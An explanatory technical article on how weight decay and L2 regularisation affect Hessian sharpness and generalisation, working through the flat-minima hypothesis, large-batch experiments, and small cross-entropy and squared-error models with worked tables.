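# Does weight decay make minima sharper? L2 regularisation, Hessian sharpness and generalisation

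## Weight decay, the Hessian and the flat-minima hypothesis

Weight decay shrinks a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, by a small fraction at every training update. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, call it "ubiquitous" in deep learning, and it usually improves accuracy on data the network has not seen. According to the flat-minima hypothesis, networks do well on new data when training ends in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change it. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, found in a series of image-classification experiments that networks trained with weight decay were more accurate but also sharper, whereas the hypothesis would suggest that they should be flatter.

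### Losses and gaps

A network computes outputs z = f(x; w) from an input x and weights w. In classification the outputs are raw scores, or logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The training loss averages a penalty ℓ over the N training examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The cross-entropy loss is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is 0.105 when this probability is 0.9 and 0.010 when it is 0.99, and it stays above zero as long as the logits are finite. The squared-error loss is ℓ = ½‖z − y‖², where y is now a list of target numbers, typically 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This loss reaches zero when the outputs z equal their targets.

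Sharpness values depend on how the loss is scaled. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) point out that PyTorch's averaged squared error divides by the number of outputs as well as the number of examples, and leaves out the ½. With ten classes, the loss and its second derivatives are a fifth of what the formula above gives, so two groups could train identical networks and report sharpness values that differ fivefold.

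Training loss is a proxy for the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution, which is estimated using a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss, or training accuracy minus test accuracy. These two gaps don't always change together. If a network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions, its test loss rises even if its test accuracy stays the same. Weight decay can also narrow a gap just by worsening the fit to the training data, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better network.

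### Two forms of weight decay

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient ∇L, the direction of steepest increase, from a small batch of examples and moves the weights a little way against it. With step size η and decay strength λ, the update is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Multiplying this out and regrouping gives w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw). The term in brackets is the gradient of L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², so shrinking the weights at each step is the same as L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on their squared length to the loss.

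Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, without the step size, so the matching L2 penalty has strength λ/η. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, their factor removes 0.05% of each weight per step, while 1 − ηλ removes 0.005%. Values of λ from two papers or pieces of code are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same factor.

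L2 regularisation and weight decay are equivalent under plain SGD but not under Adam, its most popular alternative. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its squared gradient, and it moves the weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λw is also divided by √v + ε. If two weights both equal 1, but √v is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, the penalty pulls the first towards zero about a hundred times harder. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that when an optimiser rescales gradients unevenly like this, no choice of L2 strength reproduces the uniform shrinkage of weight decay.

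Their remedy, AdamW, applies the term −ηλw separately, outside the division. On image-recognition tasks, its test error was 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with an L2 penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical AdamW setting for language models. Momentum, which averages successive gradients, causes a milder version of the same problem. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the exact equivalence holds only for unmodified SGD.

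The L2 penalty and AdamW's weight decay lead to different solutions, which matters when testing sharpness. Training on the L2-penalised loss, if it converges, ends where ∇L(w) = −λw. AdamW balances the loss gradient against a pull towards zero that is effectively stronger on weights with a history of large gradients. An experiment with AdamW therefore does not test the L2 penalty, regardless of what the parameter is called in its settings.

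### Curvature on two weights

Close to any point the loss behaves like a quadratic. For a small change d in the weights,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here H is the Hessian, the square table whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. A network with two weights is enough to show how to read it. Let the output be z = w₁w₂x, with a single training example x = 1, target 1 and squared error, so that L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The diagonal entries of H are w₂² and w₁², and the off-diagonal entry is 2w₁w₂ − 1. At w = (2, 1) this gives

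H = [1 3; 3 4]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its two principal directions, are 5.85 and −0.85: the loss bends upwards along one direction and downwards along the other. The usual summaries follow from these numbers.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | sum of the diagonal, or of the eigenvalues | 5 |
| Spectral norm | largest absolute eigenvalue | 5.85 |
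| Frobenius norm | square root of the sum of squared entries | 5.92 |

The trace is below the largest eigenvalue because the negative curvature cancels part of the positive. For this reason, *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) accepts the trace as a sharpness measure where the Hessian is positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues are positive. The two main measures also describe different steps away from a minimum. The worst step of length r raises the loss by ½r² times the largest eigenvalue, while a random step of the same length raises it on average by ½r² times the trace divided by the number of weights.

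Measured sharpness depends on whether the Hessian is computed from the loss with or without the L2 penalty. The penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue, which is negligible for the largest one but not for their sum, the trace. With ten million weights and λ = 0.0005, the penalty alone adds 5,000 to the trace, so a test that used the trace of the penalised loss would wrongly suggest that weight decay sharpens minima. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) avoids this by computing the largest eigenvalue from the training loss without the penalty. However, the end point of a run with weight decay is not quite a minimum of that loss. Its gradient there is −λw rather than zero, and its Hessian can have eigenvalues as low as −λ.

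### Splitting the Hessian

The Hessian of a network mixes the curvature of the loss function with the curvature of the network itself. Applying the chain rule twice separates them. For one training example,

H = JᵀAJ + Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂z_k) ∇²z_k

J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and ∇²z_k is the Hessian of the k-th output. The full Hessian averages this expression over the training examples. The term JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which Grosse describes in *Taylor Approximations* as the Hessian that results from replacing the network with its linear approximation. The remainder is called the residual term because its weighting factors ∂ℓ/∂z_k measure how far the outputs are from the values that minimise the loss.

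In the two-weight network at (2, 1), the output is 2 and the target is 1. Here J = (1, 2) and A = 1, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is [1 2; 2 4]. Adding the residual term, 1 × [0 1; 1 0], gives the H above. At w = (2, ½), the output equals the target, so the residual term vanishes and H = [¼ 1; 1 4], with eigenvalues 4.25 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which w₁ grows and w₂ shrinks while their product stays at 1. The minima of this loss therefore form a continuous valley floor, as they do in most large networks. Grosse describes the typical spectrum during training as having a great many zero eigenvalues, some large and small positive ones, and some slightly negative ones.

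For squared error, A is the identity matrix whatever the network predicts, and the residual factors are z − y. For cross-entropy, A = diag(p) − ppᵀ and the residual factors are p − y, where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. So only under cross-entropy does the confidence of the predictions enter the Gauss-Newton matrix directly, through A. Weight decay limits how large the logits can grow, and hence how confident the predictions become, so its effect on sharpness can depend on the loss.

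### Flat minima and the cost of precision

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the flat-minima hypothesis its standard form in *Flat Minima* (1997), which built on their shorter conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant, and argue that networks with weights in such regions overfit less.

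The argument is based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of some data minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. Describing a network means writing down its weights, and each weight needs only enough digits to keep the error acceptable. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fix a tolerable error and draw a box around the solution in which every weight vector keeps the error within that limit. If Δᵢ is half the width of the box along weight i, the description length of the weights is Σᵢ −log Δᵢ, up to a constant. If the weights lie between −4 and 4, a weight that can move by ±½ within the box falls into one of 8 cells and takes 3 bits to describe, while one that can move by only ±1/128 falls into one of 512 cells and takes 9 bits.

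At a minimum with curvature h along some direction, the weights can move √(2δ/h) in that direction before the loss rises by δ. Quadrupling the curvature halves this distance and adds one bit to the network's description. The total description length therefore depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, which is a measure of volume. Neither the Hessian's trace nor its largest eigenvalue is that sum, a distinction later discussions tend to skip. In a million-weight network, doubling the largest eigenvalue adds half a bit to the description but may double the reported sharpness.

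The number of bits needed to describe a weight also depends on the range of the weights. If weights span −2 to 2 instead of −4 to 4, and the tolerated errors are half as wide, the number of cells stays the same and so does the number of bits. Hinton and van Camp had made this dependence explicit in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, where encoding a weight takes −log p bits if p is the probability assigned to its value in advance. Weight decay follows from assuming a Gaussian distribution centred on zero for those probabilities. A network with smaller weights can therefore be in a narrower minimum without being more complex, so a rise in raw curvature under weight decay does not by itself contradict the original argument.

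In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own experiments, networks at flat minima had some large weights. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, they compared ten networks from ordinary training with ten from an algorithm that searches for flat minima. The best possible test error was 9.27%. Ordinary training exceeded it by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and the flat-minimum search by 0.00 to 0.25. The networks from the flat-minimum search relied on a single hidden unit with an input weight of 30 or −30. In another task, weights of −30 switched a hidden unit off entirely, which the paper contrasts with the effect of weight decay. The hidden units were sigmoids, whose output levels off at both ends. The large weights produced flatness by pushing units far onto the level part, where their output hardly responds to changes in their weights.

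### The large-batch experiments

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues revived interest in the hypothesis with *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They wanted to know why networks trained on large batches of examples tend to do worse on test data, even when they fit the training data equally well. They trained six classification networks with Adam and cross-entropy loss, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They ran each configuration five times from random starting points, training until the loss stopped improving.

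Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation for them, so they measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, divided by one plus the loss at the solution and multiplied by 100. Within the box, each weight w could move by up to 0.001 × (|w| + 1). The mean results were as follows.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
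|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 images | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 images | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

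In every row, the large-batch solution is less accurate and about 9 to 220 times as sharp. Keskar and colleagues call this drop in test accuracy the "generalization gap", which is not the usual meaning of the term. They explain that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so.

Accuracy consistently falls as sharpness rises, but not in proportion. On MNIST, sharpness rises about 170-fold and accuracy falls by 0.2 points, while on CIFAR-100 the shallow network becomes 9 times sharper and loses 3 points. This is only a weak objection, because MNIST leaves little room for accuracy to fall. A stronger one is a result in the paper's appendix where the sharper solution was more accurate. When Keskar and colleagues added randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored training images, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached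 65.88% accuracy with large batches and 63.05% with small ones. The large-batch sharpness was still 271, about twenty times the small-batch value from the main experiment. They did not report the small-batch sharpness for the augmented runs, but described it as similar to the earlier results.

Other researchers then examined the batch-size effect itself. A large batch means fewer updates per pass through the data, and *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) tried to close the gap by training for longer. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adapting the number of updates could close it entirely, and that training on the large ImageNet collection lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images. A second confound, which Grosse draws from the later literature in *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (2022), is batch normalisation. It rescales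 a layer's activations using statistics of the current batch, and it regularises more strongly when batches are small. All six of Keskar and colleagues' networks used it. Their experiments establish that batch size moved sharpness and accuracy together in that setting, but they are much weaker evidence that the change in one caused the change in the other. In 2026 the *Wolkowicz-Styan* paper still described the link between flatness and generalisation as "widely recognized".

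### The older case for weight decay

The classical explanation of why weight decay helps does not involve flatness. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analyse a linear network that learns by squared error from a "teacher", a network of the same form. Training examples constrain the weights only in the directions that the inputs span. In the remaining directions the data do not affect the weights, so without decay they stay at their starting values. Any decay, however small, shrinks those components to zero and selects the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

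The other benefit appears when the teacher's answers contain random noise of variance σ². Let a be the eigenvalue, along one direction, of the matrix that summarises the training inputs, and u the teacher's weight along it. Averaged over the noise, the squared error in the learned weight is

(λ²u² + σ²a) / (λ + a)²

The first term in the numerator comes from decay pulling the weight away from the teacher's value, and the second comes from the noise, which decay damps. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ²/u² for any a. For all directions together, the best λ is the noise variance divided by the mean squared teacher weight.

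If u² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the best λ is 0.2. Decay with this λ cuts the error from 2 to 0.67 in a direction with a = 0.1, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 in a direction with a = 2. Nearly all the benefit comes in the flattest directions of the training loss, where the data constrain the weight only weakly and noise can move it a long way.

In this model a is also an eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. The network is linear and the loss quadratic, so the Hessian is the same at every point of weight space, and weight decay cannot change it. In this exactly solved case, weight decay therefore improves generalisation without changing the sharpness of the training loss. Krogh and Hertz extend the result to non-linear networks by linearising around a solution, which holds strictly only for small errors in the targets. They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task of pronouncing English text, using a network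 of about 8,400 weights and λ = 0.00008. Weight decay clearly lowered the squared error on 1,000 test words and lowered the rate of wrong phonemes by a smaller proportion.

### Three questions

Grosse splits the large-batch explanation into two claims, that large batches lead to sharper minima and that sharper minima generalise worse. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. The puzzle about weight decay needs to be split in the same way, and it also raises a question about cause.

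Whether weight decay raises sharpness is an empirical question. The answer may depend on the loss (cross-entropy or squared error), the architecture, and whether sharpness is measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

Two runs that differ only in λ are not enough to show that sharper solutions generalise better. Sharpness and test accuracy can rise together between them, but λ also changes other things, such as the length of the weight vector, the confidence of the predictions and the training loss, and these will correlate with accuracy just as well. Testing whether sharpness predicts accuracy when something other than λ varies requires a wider set of runs.

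To judge whether sharpness causes either result, we need to distinguish causing poor generalisation from predicting it, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton do in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. Rescaling the weights of certain networks can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing any predictions, so high curvature cannot by itself make a network generalise badly. It could still be a useful predictor among the solutions that ordinary training reaches. Testing for a causal role requires changing sharpness deliberately, keeping the other effects of weight decay as constant as possible, and measuring whether test performance changes too.

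## Predict the effect under cross-entropy loss

A network that already classifies a training example correctly can still lower its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its logits. As the logits grow, the loss surface flattens, because the probabilities approach 1 and 0 and small changes to the weights no longer move them much. Weight decay stops this growth before the surface becomes flat. A classifier that fits its training data should therefore end up sharper with weight decay than without it, unless the decay is strong enough to spoil the fit.

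### One weight, one example

Take a two-class classifier with a single weight w and one training example, whose input is 1 and whose class is the positive one. The probability of the correct class is p = σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the loss is

L(w) = −log p = log(1 + e^(−w))

The cross-entropy loss has slope −σ(−w) and curvature p(1 − p), where p = σ(w). The curvature is ¼ at w = 0, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability, and falls towards zero as p approaches 1.

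With the penalty (λ/2)w², training ends where the two slopes cancel, at σ(−w) = λw. Solving this numerically gives the following values.

| λ | w | Probability of correct class | Training loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.137 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.97 | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | 0.0053 | 0.0052 |

Stronger decay always increases curvature here. For small λ the curvature is close to λw, and w grows roughly like ln(1/λ), so the curvature scales like λ ln(1/λ). *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) proves the same scaling for many weights and many examples. The result assumes that a linear classifier can fit the data perfectly and that the examples nearest the decision boundary span the same directions as the whole training set. Every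 Hessian eigenvalue in those directions then stays within a constant factor of λ ln(1/λ) as λ shrinks, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue scale the same way. Cutting λ tenfold should reduce sharpness by a factor of somewhat less than ten. In the table, the last two cuts reduce it by factors of 4.2 and 6.2.

The curvature in the table also never exceeds the training loss. Wu and colleagues use the general result that, for logistic regression with inputs of length at most one, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is no greater than the loss. So if training drives the loss to zero, the sharpness also goes to zero.

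Without decay, no finite weight minimises the loss, so there is no solution to put in the table. The slope −σ(−w) is negative for every finite w, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weight, ever more slowly. Starting from w = 0 with small steps, the weight satisfies e^w + w = t + 1, where t is the number of steps times the step size. For large t, w is about log t and the curvature is about 1/t. The sharpness of the unregularised classifier therefore depends on when training stops.

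The measured effect of weight decay on sharpness depends on how long training runs. At t = 100, the curvature is 0.0102 without decay and 0.0122 with λ = 0.001, so weight decay seems to sharpen the solution by a fifth. The regularised run is about 5 times as sharp at t = 1,000 and about 52 times as sharp at t = 10,000. Nearly all of the change between those two points comes from the unregularised run getting flatter, because the regularised run barely moves. A claim such as "weight decay made the minimum 50 times sharper" therefore means little without the training length or the final training loss.

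### Data the model can and cannot fit

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the same thing happens to every linear classifier on linearly separable data, where some weight vector puts all training examples on the correct side. Moving the weights along that vector lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero at a finite point and the loss has no finite minimum. They prove that over t steps of gradient descent, the weights grow like log t and the loss falls like 1/t. For almost all separable data sets, the weights grow at the same rate under softmax with several classes.

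Their proofs cover deep networks only in special cases, such as when the layers below the last one have stopped changing, but they observed similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and its weight norm rose from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The longer an unregularised network trains, the more a comparison with a regularised one depends on whether the generalisation gap is measured in loss or in accuracy.

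When the classes overlap, the weights stop growing even without weight decay. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) describes this case. The weights misclassify some example whichever direction they point in, so the loss goes to infinity as they grow without limit. The loss then has a single finite minimum, and gradient descent converges to it.

Suppose the one-weight example now has ten training points, all with input 1, nine in the positive class and one in the negative. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where w = log 9 ≈ 2.20 and the curvature is 0.090, however long training continues. Weight decay of λ = 0.001 raises the curvature to 0.092, and λ = 0.01 raises it to 0.106. Decay therefore still sharpens the minimum, but by at most 17%, whereas the curvature in the separable example rose from zero to 0.032 over the same range of λ. Label smoothing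 deliberately produces the same finite minimum by replacing the target probability of 1 with a value such as 0.9.

In Granziol's simplest test, a linear classifier of MNIST digits, raising λ fivefold increased the largest eigenvalue by only 12%. The λ ln(1/λ) law would predict roughly a fourfold rise on separable data, so overlap between the classes is one possible reason for the smaller increase.

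For a linear model, many data sets fall between the two cases. Ji and Telgarsky show that weight space splits into two perpendicular parts. The weights settle at finite values in the directions spanned by the overlapping examples and keep growing like ln t in the remaining directions. The overlapping examples keep contributing curvature, so the Hessian trace levels off above zero even without weight decay.

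Separability depends on the model as well as the data. A linear classifier may be unable to separate two images with nearly identical pixels and different labels, but a large network usually can. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko et al., 2023) reports that ResNet-18 image classifiers reached zero training error both with and without weight decay. The separable case is therefore the better guide to weight decay's effect on such networks.

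### Softmax with many classes

With more than two classes, the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces p(1 − p) in the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀAJ. The trace of A is 1 − Σ p_c². The table gives this trace for ten classes when the nine incorrect classes share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of correct class | Trace of A | Largest eigenvalue of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (uniform guess) | 0.900 | 0.100 |
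| 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0.189 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Above a probability of about 0.5, the trace of A and its largest eigenvalue both fall as confidence rises. Weight decay limits confidence, so it keeps both higher. Below 0.5, the trace still falls as confidence rises, but the largest eigenvalue grows. Decay strong enough to push a ten-class model back towards uniform guessing therefore raises the trace and lowers the largest eigenvalue. A test that reports only one of the two could miss this.

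Once the model is confident and correct, the trace of A is close to 2(1 − p_y), which is about twice the loss on that example. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that A shrinks as the probabilities approach 1 and 0, even when the model favours the wrong class. They call this a "spurious" way to reduce sharpness, since it requires no improvement in the function the network computes. An unregularised classifier can reduce sharpness this way just by training for longer.

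The other factor, J, measures how strongly the logits respond to the weights. In a linear model J depends only on the inputs, but in a deep network it usually grows with the weights. Weight decay then pushes sharpness up through A and down through J.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured both factors during training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, using the whole training set for every gradient. Late in training, the gap between the correct class's logit and the next-highest logit widened, and A shrank. Sharpness fell even though the largest eigenvalue of the averaged JᵀJ kept rising to the end, so the change in A outweighed the change in J. When they trained a small network with squared error, where A cannot shrink, sharpness rose almost throughout. These runs varied training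 time rather than λ, so they support the mechanism but don't test weight decay itself.

MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, apply the same reasoning to weight decay. They argue that sharpness normally tracks how strongly a network's output responds to its input, but that factors including the curvature of the loss function can break this link. They explain Granziol's results as one such exception.

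The step size η also limits the effect. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there, which they called the edge of stability. With η = 0.01, the limit is about 200. Weight decay cannot push the largest eigenvalue far above this limit, so two runs can differ greatly in sharpness only if the unregularised one has dropped well below it. If both runs stop while still at the edge of stability, they will have nearly the same sharpness whatever their λ.

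### A falling exponential against a growing polynomial

Granziol argues generally that A should dominate. When the training loss is small, cross-entropy is approximately a sum of exponentials of the gaps between wrong and correct logits. The logits behave like polynomials in the weights, because each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights. Differentiating twice therefore gives a polynomial times an exponential. As the weights grow and the loss approaches zero, the exponential falls faster than the polynomial rises, so the Hessian shrinks. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, so it should keep the Hessian larger. Granziol adds that finite numerical precision stops the Hessian from reaching exactly zero.

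The argument concerns a limit, and it leaves open how small the loss must be. Granziol's own motivating example, a product of three weights under an exponential loss, is simple enough to answer this. For one correctly classified example, write the loss as

L = exp(−w₁w₂w₃)

and set all three weights to w. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is w⁴exp(−w³), so the trace is 3w⁴exp(−w³). Here 3w⁴ is the squared length of J, and exp(−w³) is both the loss and its curvature in the output. The trace rises with w at first, peaks at w³ = 4/3, and then falls. At the peak the loss is exp(−4/3) ≈ 0.26. Only when the loss is below this value does holding the weights down raise the trace. Above it, smaller weights mean a smaller trace.

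With the L2 penalty, the loss has a stationary point where all the weights equal w and λ = w·exp(−w³), so we can follow the solution as λ varies.

| λ | w³ | Training loss | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.58 | 0.0005 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 5.15 | 0.006 | 0.155 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 2.62 | 0.072 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 1.81 | 0.16 | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.28 | 1.16 | 0.56 |
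| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From λ = 0.001 to 0.2, both measures rise with decay, as Granziol predicts. From 0.2 to 0.3, the trace keeps rising but the largest eigenvalue falls. Beyond λ ≈ 0.5, the only solution left is w = 0, where the network has learned nothing and the loss is flat to second order. An experimenter who compared λ = 0.2 with λ = 0.4 would conclude that weight decay flattens minima.

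The last two columns differ because they include every second derivative. Granziol's formula for this Hessian sets the trace equal to the largest eigenvalue, which holds only for a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue. Differentiating the loss with respect to w₁ and then w₂ gives two terms,

∂²L/∂w₁∂w₂ = (w₁w₂w₃² − w₃)·exp(−w₁w₂w₃)

and Granziol's matrix contains only the first. Leaving out −w₃ amounts to dropping the residual term and keeping the Gauss-Newton matrix. With equal weights, the full eigenvalues are (3w⁴ − 2w)exp(−w³) once and w·exp(−w³) twice. The omission does not affect the trace, since the missing terms are all off the diagonal, and its effect on the largest eigenvalue fades as the weights grow: about 9% at λ = 0.001, but half of the true value's size at λ = 0.1 would be an exaggeration, as the overstatement there is about a third. Granziol's conclusion about low losses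 therefore survives, but this example does not show that the Hessian has rank one.

The exponential only approximates cross-entropy, and the approximation is already rough at a loss of 0.26. With the exact two-class loss, log(1 + exp(−w³)), the trace peaks at w³ ≈ 1.84, where the loss is about 0.15 and the correct class has probability 0.86. This threshold loss also depends on depth. For a product of k equal weights, it is 0.69 with one weight, 0.19 with two and 0.15 with three, and it approaches 0.09 as k increases. Decay never lowered the curvature in the one-weight example because 0.69 is the loss of a uniform guess between two classes.

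These thresholds come from models with one training example and no layers in the usual sense, so they aren't exact cut-offs for a real network. They do suggest that weight decay is more likely to sharpen minima when the mean training loss is well below 0.1 than when it is 0.3.

### Checks before the comparison

The first thing to check is the loss in the training code. The prediction requires cross-entropy, or another loss that keeps falling as the correct logit grows, with targets of exactly 1 and 0. Under squared error, A stays constant, and *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* reports that weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness with this loss. Label smoothing or heavy label noise should weaken the effect, for the reason explained in the nine-in-ten example.

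The next step is to compare training accuracy with and without decay. If both are near 100%, the logits would keep growing without decay. If either is well below that, many examples still have intermediate probabilities, and changes in J may determine the result. Language models are usually in this second group because they pass through their training data only about once. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the training loss of such models. The argument for sharper minima requires a higher training loss, so it gives no reason to expect them there.

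Comparing runs requires the final cross-entropy of each, without the L2 penalty, as well as the accuracy, because two networks with no training errors can differ in loss by a factor of thousands. The run with decay should have the higher cross-entropy. If it does not, any difference in sharpness needs another explanation. In the ResNet experiments of D'Angelo and colleagues, runs with the same λ converged to the same training loss after the step size dropped, as one would expect if λ sets the level at which the loss stops falling. A run without decay has no such level, so its sharpness should be measured at several points in training and reported with the loss at each.

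The range of λ should be wide enough to show sharpness rising and then falling. Two values are not enough, because they could lie on opposite sides of a peak and look like a steady increase. A reasonable sweep includes zero, several values a factor of three to ten apart, and at least one that visibly reduces training accuracy. Sharpness should increase with λ while the training loss remains low, then level off or drop as the fit gets worse. If sharpness drops while the training loss is still close to zero, the cross-entropy argument has failed for that network, and the cause most likely lies in J.

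## Predict the effect under squared-error loss

Squared error removes the main reason for expecting weight decay to sharpen minima. Because A is constant, decay can change the Gauss-Newton matrix only through J, the response of the outputs to the weights. In linear regression, as in Krogh and Hertz's model, decay leaves the Hessian unchanged. In a network with several layers, smaller weights usually make J smaller, which tends to make minima flatter. There are exceptions, and in practice the step size can completely hide the effect.

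### Two weights

The two-weight network that introduced the Hessian is also the smallest example with more than one layer. With weights a and b and a target y, its loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − y)²

The trace of its Hessian is a² + b². The L2 penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²), so in this network weight decay penalises the trace itself.

For y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the gradient with the penalty is zero where b(ab − 1) = −λa and a(ab − 1) = −λb. These equations give a² = b², and the non-zero solution has a² = 1 − λ = 0.9, so the trace is 1.8. Without decay, any pair with ab = 1 fits the target exactly, including a = 4 and b = ¼, where the trace is 16.06.

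Most of that difference comes from balancing the two weights. The exact fit a = b = 1 has a trace of 2, so shrinking the product from 1 to 0.9 only lowers the trace from 2 to 1.8. Any positive λ balances the weights eventually, but small values take a long time. Without decay, gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so any initial imbalance remains. At an exact fit the trace is √((a² − b²)² + 4), which is 2 if the weights start balanced and can be arbitrarily large if they don't.

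With weight decay, the imbalance shrinks like e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size η. It falls to 1% of its initial value at t ≈ 23 for λ = 0.1 and at t ≈ 4,600 for λ = 0.0005, which takes about 46,000 steps if η = 0.1. A network may fit its training data long before then, so an experimenter who stops as soon as the loss is low could miss most of the flattening.

The table follows the balanced solution as λ increases.

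| λ | a² = b² | Training loss | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.045 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The trace keeps falling as λ increases, but the largest eigenvalue starts to rise again once λ exceeds 0.5. By then the fit is poor and the residual term dominates the Hessian. At λ = 1 both weights are zero and the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the trace is zero. As with cross-entropy, predictions about the direction of the effect are reliable only while the network still fits its data.

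### Deep linear networks

Kamber and Parhi analyse the same problem with any number of weights. For a target m and a product of k weights, they minimise

(m − w_k⋯w₁)² + (λ/k) Σ wᵢ²

For k = 2 this is twice the penalised loss above, with a λ twice as large. They prove that the weights at any global minimum have the same absolute value w, and that every global minimum has the same product of weights, except for two special values of m. All global minima therefore have the same Hessian eigenvalues. With the penalty included, k − 1 of these equal 4λ/k and the last is 2k·w^(2k−2) + 4λ/k − 2λ. The derivation divides by the weights, so these formulas apply only when w is non-zero.

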